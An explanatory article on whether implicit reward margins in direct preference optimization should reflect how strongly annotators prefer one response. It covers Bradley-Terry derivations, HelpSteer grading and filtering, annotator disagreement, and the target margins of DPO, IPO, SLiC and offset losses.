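# Should implicit reward margins track the strength of human preference?

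## What is an implicit reward margin?

An implicit reward margin measures how far training has shifted a language model towards the response an annotator preferred and away from another response to the same prompt, compared with the model before that training. The quantity comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for fitting a language model to people's judgements of its output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a simpler replacement for the reinforcement learning that developers had previously used.

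DPO became popular. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter in a textbook on learning from human feedback, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Training software now routinely logs the average margin along with the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

### Preference pairs and rewards

DPO learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are rarely this clear. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same textbook, Lambert points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be right or both wrong.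 Lambert also says that in most of the popular datasets for this kind of training, a strong language model, rather than a person, picks the chosen response by rating other models' outputs.

A record that A beat B is not yet a number. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices come about. It gives each response a score $r$, the reward, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

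$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the lead, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*.

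Before DPO, developers fitted these rewards with a separate reward model. They took a language model, added a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single score, and trained it on the pairs with the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice, so it falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

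### How DPO does without the reward model

With a reward model in hand, the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to write responses that score well. But a reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a language model trained on its scores without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

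$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses produced by the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Beta sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a higher beta keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Hugging Face's default is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues also used 0.1 by default, but 0.5 for summarization.

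This objective has an exact solution. Lambert reaches it by dividing through by beta and folding the reward into the logarithm. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that no choice of $\pi$ affects. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

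The optimal policy's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to one. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

The obstacle is $Z(x)$. It is a sum over every response that anyone could write to the prompt, and no computer can carry it out. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward instead:

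$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The difference then depends on $\beta$ and four probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under each of the two language models. A computer can calculate each probability in one pass over the text.

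DPO runs this result in reverse. It treats the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, as though it were already the best model for some unknown reward, and adjusts the model until that reward fits the pairs. The implicit reward of a response, written $\hat r$, is beta times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the reference model. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response $y_c$ minus that of the rejected response $y_r$:

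$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big), \qquad m = \hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the margin in place of the difference in scores, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(m)]$$

Because $Z(x)$ varies across prompts, responses to two different prompts can both have an implicit reward of 0.2 without being equally good. Margins avoid this problem because each is a difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it makes sense to compare margins across pairs.

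### A worked example

A language model builds a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The result is tiny, so people work with its logarithm. Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that the log-probabilities of one pair come out like this:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
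|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected response | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into 0.62, which is the modelled probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen response. The loss on the pair is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the two models were identical and every pair had a margin of zero.

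That modest margin reflects large changes in probability. The trained model is about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With a beta of 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 2.5 and a modelled probability of 0.92, so a margin is hard to interpret without knowing its beta.

A positive margin also does not imply that the model is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one, because the margin measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −44 and the rejected one −40, and training moves these to −43 and −41. The margin is 0.2, but the trained model is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

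Training proceeds by small steps that lower the loss, and the gradient fixes their direction and size:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair. It comes from the slope of $-\log \sigma(m)$, which is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, or $-\sigma(-m)$. The weight is therefore the probability the model gives to the annotator picking the rejected response. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. In the example it is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. A pair with a margin of −3, where the implicit rewards rank the responses in the wrong order, gets a weight of 0.95, and a pair with a margin of 3 gets 0.05.

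The loss and its gradient don't depend on how much better the annotator found the chosen response. A pair's weight in the gradient depends on its current margin, and the label determines only which response should have the higher reward. Two pairs with a margin of 0.5 get the same weight, even if the annotator found one choice obvious and the other close. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) object to this in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* because annotators often do report the degree of preference. For Llama 2, for instance, annotators chose among grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

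### Margin, offset and target margin

Papers use the word "margin" for several quantities. The "implicit reward margin" that Hugging Face logs is $m$ as defined above, which *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) calls the "implicit reward gap". Elsewhere, a "margin" is a number that the developer picks in advance.

Amini and colleagues call such a number an offset, $\Delta$, and subtract it from the margin inside the loss, which becomes $-\log \sigma(m - \Delta)$. The margin must now reach $\Delta$ before the loss falls to the value that plain DPO gives at a margin of zero. In the worked example, an offset of 1 leaves the margin at 0.5, because the two models have not changed. But it raises the weight on the pair from 0.38 to 0.62, so further training will push the margin up faster.

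Other names for this kind of number are less helpful. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the number in SLiC-HF, a method about as old as DPO, as a "margin hyperparameter". *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the one in SimPO, a later variant that drops the reference model, as the "target reward margin".

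The term "target margin" can be misleading. Strictly, a target margin is the margin at which a loss is smallest. The loss $(m - 0.5)^2$ has a target margin of 0.5, so margins of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally bad. The DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, has no target margin because it keeps falling as $m$ grows. Subtracting an offset from $m$ shifts the curve sideways but doesn't give it a minimum.

### Win rate and accuracy

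Researchers who compare these methods rely mostly on two measures. One is win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to one from a fixed baseline. In the summarization test of Rafailov and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO reached a win rate of 61%, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They also checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of human judges. Lambert warns that models such as GPT-4 tend to prefer longer answers and answers that resemble their own, so a model can raise its win rate by writing longer answers without improving them.

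A DPO-trained model can be scored for accuracy as a reward model, using its implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs unseen in training on which the chosen response gets the higher reward, counting ties as half. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO picks the right response 55.4% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of separately trained reward models, reaches 68.0% with a version built on the same Llama 3.1 base and 70.0% with one built on Qwen3. Because the Tülu model and the first Skywork model share a base, size can't explain the gap between them, but differences in training data could.

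Accuracy counts any positive margin as correct, whether it is 0.01 or 5, so a model could score perfectly even if its largest margins were on the pairs that annotators found hardest to choose between. Win rate is based on finished responses and doesn't involve margins.

It is not obvious that a pair an annotator marks "much better" should end training with a larger margin than a pair marked "slightly better". In the derivation of DPO, a perfectly trained model's margin equals the difference in reward between the two responses, so it is natural to expect larger margins where people see larger differences. But the Bradley-Terry model ties reward to how often people choose one response over another, and people may choose a response nearly every time while thinking it only a little better.

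## What is the strength of a preference, and how well do people report it?

The "strength" of a preference can mean how much better an annotator thinks one response is, how sure the annotator is about which is better, or how many annotators would make the same choice. The word is clearest when used only for the first, with "confidence" and "agreement" for the other two. All three often rise together, because a large difference in quality is usually easy to see and agree on, but one can be high while another is low.

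If two copies of a recipe are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly every annotator will pick the clean copy and feel certain about it, even though it is only slightly better. If only one of two long proofs is valid, that proof is far better, but an annotator who can't find the error in the other is close to guessing. And if one answer to a simple question runs to 300 words and the other to 50, each annotator may firmly believe that one of them is much better while the group splits evenly over which one.

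### What choices can reveal

The Bradley-Terry model represents all of this with one quantity, the difference in reward. A probability of 0.75 might describe an annotator who would pick A three times out of four, an annotator who is 75% sure of A, or a group in which three people out of four pick A. In each case, the model makes A's reward 1.1 higher than B's. If 99% of annotators pick the clean recipe and 55% pick the valid proof, the differences are 4.6 and 0.2, so the spelling mistake affects reward more than twenty times as much as the broken proof.

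Reading choice frequencies as differences in value is an old idea. Starting with Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century, psychologists built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. Davidson and Marschak applied the idea to preferences in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). In their version, a person chooses $a$ over $b$ at least as often as $c$ over $d$ exactly when the difference in utility between $a$ and $b$ is at least as large as that between $c$ and $d$. The economist Gerard Debreu worked out when such utilities exist in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Besides some continuity conditions, he required that if a person picks $a$ over $b$ at least as often as $c$ over $d$, the person also picks $a$ over $c$ at least as often as $b$ over $d$. The utilities are then fixed except for their zero point and unit, so it makes sense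 to call one difference twice another. A year later, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula from an axiom about choice.

Many economists rejected this line of thought because they were ordinalists, who held that only the order of utilities is meaningful. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe the philosopher Patrick Suppes as breaking with ordinalism by letting utility represent differences in preference while still tying it to choices. Davidson and Marschak built on Suppes's axioms.

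The theory requires that no choice be certain, which matters for preference data. Davidson and Marschak point out that a person will always take six cents over five, and will always take a large sum over nothing. Both frequencies are 1, so the rule would make the two differences in value equal, which is absurd. Once people always choose the same way, their choices can't show how much stronger one preference is than another. The theory also describes one person facing the same choice many times, whereas a preference dataset usually has a single vote from each of a few people. Treating their votes as repeated choices by one person assumes that they all value the responses alike.

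Even when no choice is certain, frequencies measure differences in value only if every choice is equally noisy. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write down a model in which the noise varies by prompt. An annotator sees each response's reward plus a random error, and picks whichever total is higher:

$$U_A = r_A + q\,\varepsilon_A, \qquad U_B = r_B + q\,\varepsilon_B, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{q}\right)$$

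The errors $\varepsilon$ follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, because the difference between two such errors gives exactly the logistic function. The noise scale $q$ depends on the prompt and would be higher for an unclear request or a topic the annotator knows little about. If $q = 1$ for every prompt, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Choices reveal only the gap divided by the noise, because multiplying both by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. DPO fits the pairs as though $q$ were 1 on every prompt, so if the noise does vary, the margin of a perfectly trained model equals the gap divided by the noise. A large margin could then come from a large difference in quality or from a small difference that was easy to see.

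Graded labels offer a way out, though it depends on an assumption. Suppose that annotators report "much better" whenever the perceived difference, noise included, passes a fixed cutpoint of 2.5 units of reward:

| | Gap | Noise scale | Chance of picking A | Chance of grading A "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Second prompt | 10 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The two prompts get similar choices but different grades. If annotators adjusted to the second prompt and used "much better" only for differences above 25, the last figure would drop back to 0.18 and the two prompts would again look the same. In Khorasani and colleagues' model of graded labels, cutpoints that shift freely between prompts can absorb any change in the noise. Grades therefore add information about size only to the extent that "much better" means the same thing across prompts.

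If each grade were worth a known amount of reward, the known offsets could also determine the noise scale, $q$. Suppose a model gives each comparison a score of $(\text{gap} - \text{offset})/q$. For three responses to one prompt, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. Adding the scores for A against B and B against C, then subtracting the score for A against C, therefore cancels the gaps and leaves only offsets divided by $q$. If every offset is 1, the result is $-1/q$, which determines $q$. If the offsets are 1, 1 and 2, in that order, the result is zero for any $q$. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the offsets determine the scale unless they can all be written as differences between numbers assigned to the individual responses.

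A single pair of distinct responses never passes this test, and the public data consist almost entirely of single pairs. HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, has 6,766 training comparisons across 6,765 prompts, and none of the prompts pass. In its larger successor, HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts pass. Khorasani and colleagues, who train models with a learned noise scale, therefore had to estimate that scale by pooling prompts with similar features, and they don't claim that their estimate recovers the true noise.

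### How annotators grade a pair

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected graded labels for the HelpSteer2 prompts. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Each annotator first rated both responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities, then compared them on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so that annotators would have to pick a side, but they could decline if both responses were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless.

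The guidelines were meant to keep the cutpoints consistent by tying each grade to particular kinds of difference. "Much better" was for cases such as one correct answer and one incorrect answer. "Better" was for two correct answers, one of which was clearer or better formatted. "Slightly better" was for differences that were minor "or a matter of personal preference". In one example, the prompt asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters. One response uses capitals and gets respiration wrong, so the other is graded "much better".

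These definitions again mix different meanings of strength. People are likely to disagree on matters of personal preference, whether or not they feel strongly, so the lowest grade, "slightly better", covers both small gaps and contested ones. It also covers ties, because under the guidelines annotators who saw no difference were to choose the shorter response. Some "slightly better" labels therefore reflect the length rule rather than a preference.

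Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed only moderately before any cleaning of the labels, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The weighting penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 far more than one between −1 and 1.

Two rounds of filtering raised kappa. For each pair, the team kept the three labels closest to one another and averaged them, rounding to a whole number. It dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest labels still differed by more than two points, such as a pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3, and kappa rose to 0.843. It then dropped every pair with a rounded average of zero, about 22% of the remainder, which raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

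### What the filters throw away

Much of that rise comes from the selection procedure, because keeping the three labels that agree best would raise kappa even if annotators had chosen the discarded labels just as carefully. The figure of 0.878 describes the consistency of the training set, while 0.489 is the better guide to how well one annotator's grade predicts another's.

The filters remove dissenting labels in particular. Labels of −3, 1, 2 and 2 become 1, 2 and 2, and the pair enters the dataset as "better" with no record that one annotator found the other response much better. Because the scale has no zero, three labels that disagree on direction can lie within two points of one another only if all of them are 1 or −1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped. The remaining labels in every pair that survives both filters therefore agree on direction, so a method trained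 on these grades can't learn to distinguish how strong a preference is from how widely it is shared.

When several people grade the same pair, the spread of their grades is the most direct evidence of how noisy the judgement is, so it also matters for the noise scale. The filters remove the widest disagreements, and averaging hides most of the rest.

Filtering improved the reward model's score on RewardBench, a test in which every pair has a known right answer. Wang and colleagues' model scored 93.7% when trained on the cleaned data. Keeping the pairs with a wide spread lowered the score to 92.7%, and using all the labels instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3%. If the aim is to pick the right answer to a question that has one, the discarded labels were probably mostly noise. RewardBench is less informative about pairs where people reasonably want different things, because each of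 its pairs has a single winner.

The grades also have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of the strong preferences had a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. Where the ratings were equal, annotators still consistently favoured one response 45.5% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that direct comparison picks up finer differences. But the same annotators gave the ratings moments before the grades, so the correlation mainly shows that they were consistent with themselves and is not an independent check on how well people report strength.

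Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built that link into the annotator instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators were told that "slightly better" should go with a difference of at most 1 point in overall helpfulness, "better" with 1 or 2 points, and "much better" with 2 or more, so a two-point difference could receive either of the top two grades. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions graded the dataset's 40,476 pairs, and kappa was 0.890 after similar filtering.

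The same grade in HelpSteer3 doesn't seem to mean the same strength of preference in every subset. Labels cluster around −2 and 2 in the general, science and programming subsets, but around zero in the multilingual subset. Translated ran the multilingual annotation and Scale AI ran the rest, and Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. The second explanation fits better with the older HelpSteer2 data, which Scale AI also annotated. Those labels cluster around zero too, and the prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. However, the guidelines also changed between the two datasets. If the companies did set different cutpoints between grades, an offset of 2 for every label of 2 would require the same implicit reward margin for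 pairs that differ in strength of preference.

### Does a stronger grade predict agreement?

If grades measure anything stable, annotators should agree more often where the grades are stronger. Wang and colleagues assumed this when they argued that labelling errors are more common among slight preferences. Khorasani and colleagues tested it on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's label and using the others to predict which response that annotator preferred. They kept only cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, and sorted these by the average strength of their grades.

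| Average strength of the other grades | Hidden labels | Hidden annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| Strong (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the strong and weak groups is 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.98 to 4.32). In a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 hidden labels, the difference was 4.2 points.

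This pattern is weaker evidence for the grades than it looks, because the filter on HelpSteer3 is enough to produce it. The filter kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if they spread over more than two points. (The audit's 7,165 hidden labels come from 2,467 pairs, just under three for each.) If two annotators gave a 2, a third label of −1 would make the spread 3, and the pair would be dropped. The same holds for any two labels on one side that average 1.5 or more. The only dissent that can survive is a −1 against two 1s, or the mirror image, and those cases all fall in the weak group. Agreement in the other two groups had to be 100%, whatever the annotators thought of the responses. A fair test would need the labels from before filtering.

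Khorasani and colleagues kept only cases where the other annotators were unanimous, so they caution that the 100% figures don't mean people always agree about strong preferences. They also note that they don't know the true gap or the true noise for any pair, so higher agreement could reflect a larger gap or less noise.

Even an audit on raw labels would not show that the grades are equally spaced, with the step from "slightly better" to "better" as large as the step from "better" to "much better". The audit uses only the direction of the hidden label, and agreement was already 100% for "better". The 96.35% agreement for "slightly better" converts to a Bradley-Terry lead of about 3.3, but 100% converts to an infinite lead for both higher grades. The frequencies therefore can't place "better" and "much better" at different distances, which is Davidson and Marschak's difficulty with choices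 that are always made the same way. Yet a method that uses 1, 2 and 3 as offsets assumes equal steps.

The audit doesn't show that the annotators' confidence is calibrated either. Confidence is calibrated if annotators who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. The HelpSteer annotators gave only a degree of difference, not a probability, so this can't be checked. Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are right, since two annotators can share a mistake or a taste for long answers.

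### Why annotators disagree

Filtering out disagreement between annotators would lose little information if most of it came from carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagree. They obtained and released individual annotations for two datasets that had been public only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, calling one response slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. For HelpSteer2, they took the difference between each annotator's two helpfulness ratings as that person's preference.

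They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 ratings, both lower than the 0.489 for the raw HelpSteer2-Preference grades.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and marked the causes, often more than one for a pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One model wrote 356 words of considerations when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the other wrote 53. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of pairs, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a database and the other printed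 a command prompt, and both are fair readings. Factual errors and garbled output played a part in only 14% and 24%. The sample is small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6), so the exact shares are rough. But errors would have to be far more common than they found for carelessness to be the main cause of the divergence.

When annotators disagree about a pair, their individual preferences can still be strong. Among 500 MultiPref test pairs, 74 had annotators who significantly preferred opposite responses. Their grades would average near zero, the same as for two responses that nobody could tell apart, so a single number for the pair can't show whether people were indifferent or divided.

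### What reward models do with contested pairs

Many datasets settle such cases by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues asked what reward models learn from this. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some with one majority label for each pair and some with every annotator's label as a separate example. They then measured how decisively each model favoured one response on unseen pairs. The figures are the average probability a model gave to the response that it ranked higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference:

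| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators see a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Annotators disagree | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models gave ties smaller reward gaps, so the gaps carry some information about preference strength. But the gaps were nearly as large when people disagreed as when they agreed, and on MultiPref the pairs people disagreed about most strongly got the largest gaps. Training on every label shrank the gaps for all kinds of pairs but hardly helped the models distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

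That is a little surprising, because the Bradley-Terry loss can represent a split vote. If two annotators prefer A and two prefer B, the loss on that pair is lowest when the rewards are equal. But the test pairs were new to the models, so to give them small reward gaps, a model would have to recognise from the text alone which differences divide people. It would probably score a long, well-formatted answer as a clear winner if similar answers had won most of their comparisons in training. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure DPO margins, but the DPO loss has the same form, so it wouldn't prevent the same outcome.

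They also tried to detect disagreement by treating pairs with small reward gaps as contested, but this worked no better than guessing. They measured it with AUROC, here the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two leading reward models from other developers, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

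A reward model did better when it predicted an average and a variance for each response instead of a single reward, with training fitting these to the whole spread of annotators' labels. A reward difference under 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. This approach raised AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred response. Another design, which predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are modest, and the fixed boundaries again rely on the assumption that a grade means the same thing everywhere. But the results show that the size of a preference and the agreement among annotators can be modelled separately if the individual labels are available for training.

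Language models used as judges have the same weakness as the standard reward models. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it declared a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). A clear verdict from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with it.

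## What size of margin do the standard objectives ask for?

The DPO loss has no target margin for a pair with a single label, but it does have one when annotators split. Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefers response A to response B, and let $m$ be A's implicit reward minus B's. Each vote for A contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss and each vote for B contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so the average is

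$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - p$. It is zero where the modelled probability of preferring A equals the share of annotators who do prefer it, which gives a target margin of

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The target margin is 0.41 if 60% of voters prefer A and 1.39 if 80% do. It depends only on how the votes divide, not on how strongly each voter prefers A.

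### Targets under other losses

Identity preference optimization (IPO), proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Up to a constant factor, the loss is $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ for a vote for A and $(m+\tfrac12)^2$ for a vote for B. The average loss is lowest when the margin is $\tfrac12 p - \tfrac12(1-p)$, or $\tfrac12(2p-1)$, so the target rises linearly from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for a unanimous vote. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family, writes the IPO loss as $(m-1)^2$, doubling every target. With beta also doubled, this version gives the same trained model as the original.

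SLiC uses a hinge loss, which Tang and colleagues write as $\max(0, 1-m)$, leaving out the original method's extra supervised term. For a single vote, this loss falls until the margin reaches 1 and is zero beyond that. With votes on both sides, the average loss between $-1$ and 1 is $1-(2p-1)m$, which falls as $m$ increases if a majority prefers A. Beyond $m = 1$, the votes for B make the average rise again, so the target is 1 whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer A.

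A constant offset $\Delta$, like the one in SimPO, raises the logistic loss's target. The offset counts against whichever response the annotator chose, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$ for a vote for A and $-\log\sigma(-m-\Delta)$ for a vote for B. The average is lowest where $p\,\sigma(\Delta-m) = (1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta+m)$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m^* = \log\frac{(2p-1)+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)e^{-2\Delta}}}{2(1-p)e^{-\Delta}}$$

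which reduces to DPO's target when $\Delta = 0$. Take $p = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 1$. At DPO's own target of 1.39, the votes for A now push the margin up with a total weight of 0.32, while the votes for B push it down with only 0.18. The two balance at a margin of about 2.15.

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | SLiC (hinge at 1) | Logistic loss with offset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
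| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1 | 2.15 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 3.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 1 | 5.59 |
| 100% | no finite value | 0.50 | 1 or more | no finite value |

The margin has the same sign in all four columns, but its size differs, so a margin of 0.3 from an IPO model and a margin of 1.39 from a DPO model can correspond to the same vote. Tang and colleagues require only that a loss slope downwards at a margin of zero, which is enough to push the margin towards the winning response. Many functions meet that condition, including the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, which they borrow from an older classification algorithm. Its target margin is exactly half of DPO's.

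Near an even split, DPO's target is about four times IPO's, so the two differ mainly in scale. They diverge near unanimity, where DPO's target rises much more steeply. Going from 98% to 98.7% agreement adds 0.41 to DPO's target, as much as going from 50% to 60%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider it potentially undesirable for a small change near 100% to count as much as a large one near 50%.

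IPO reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, IPO's target margin is 0.49 for the misspelt recipe and 0.05 for the broken proof, so the spelling mistake still gets about ten times the margin, down from more than twenty times under DPO.

The constant offset also distorts the scale, adding nothing to the margin at an even split, 0.77 at 80% agreement and nearly the full 1 at 99%. At 80% agreement, the logistic function would convert the inflated margin of 2.15 into a 90% preference for A.

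### Why single labels leave DPO without a target

Most preference datasets record only one winner for each pair, so the loss treats every preference as unanimous, as it does with the filtered HelpSteer labels. DPO then has no finite target margin, because a wider margin always lowers the loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this the main argument for IPO. They begin with an objective that covers both methods:

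$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[\Psi(p)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the trained model's response to a response from the model that produced the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$, which goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1. No finite penalty can outweigh an infinite reward, so if people always prefer A to B, the best model never writes B, however large the penalty's weight $\beta$ is.

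IPO sets $\Psi(p) = p$, which is at most 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy even when one response is always preferred. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says this bound is why IPO avoids the overoptimization that affects DPO.

The same problem arises when people disagree but the recorded votes are unanimous. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A dataset with one vote per pair records A as the winner four times out of five, and three annotators all pick A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). In both cases, DPO's target margin should be 1.39, but its loss keeps falling as the margin grows beyond that. When the only vote goes to B, the loss pushes the margin without limit towards B, even though most people prefer A.

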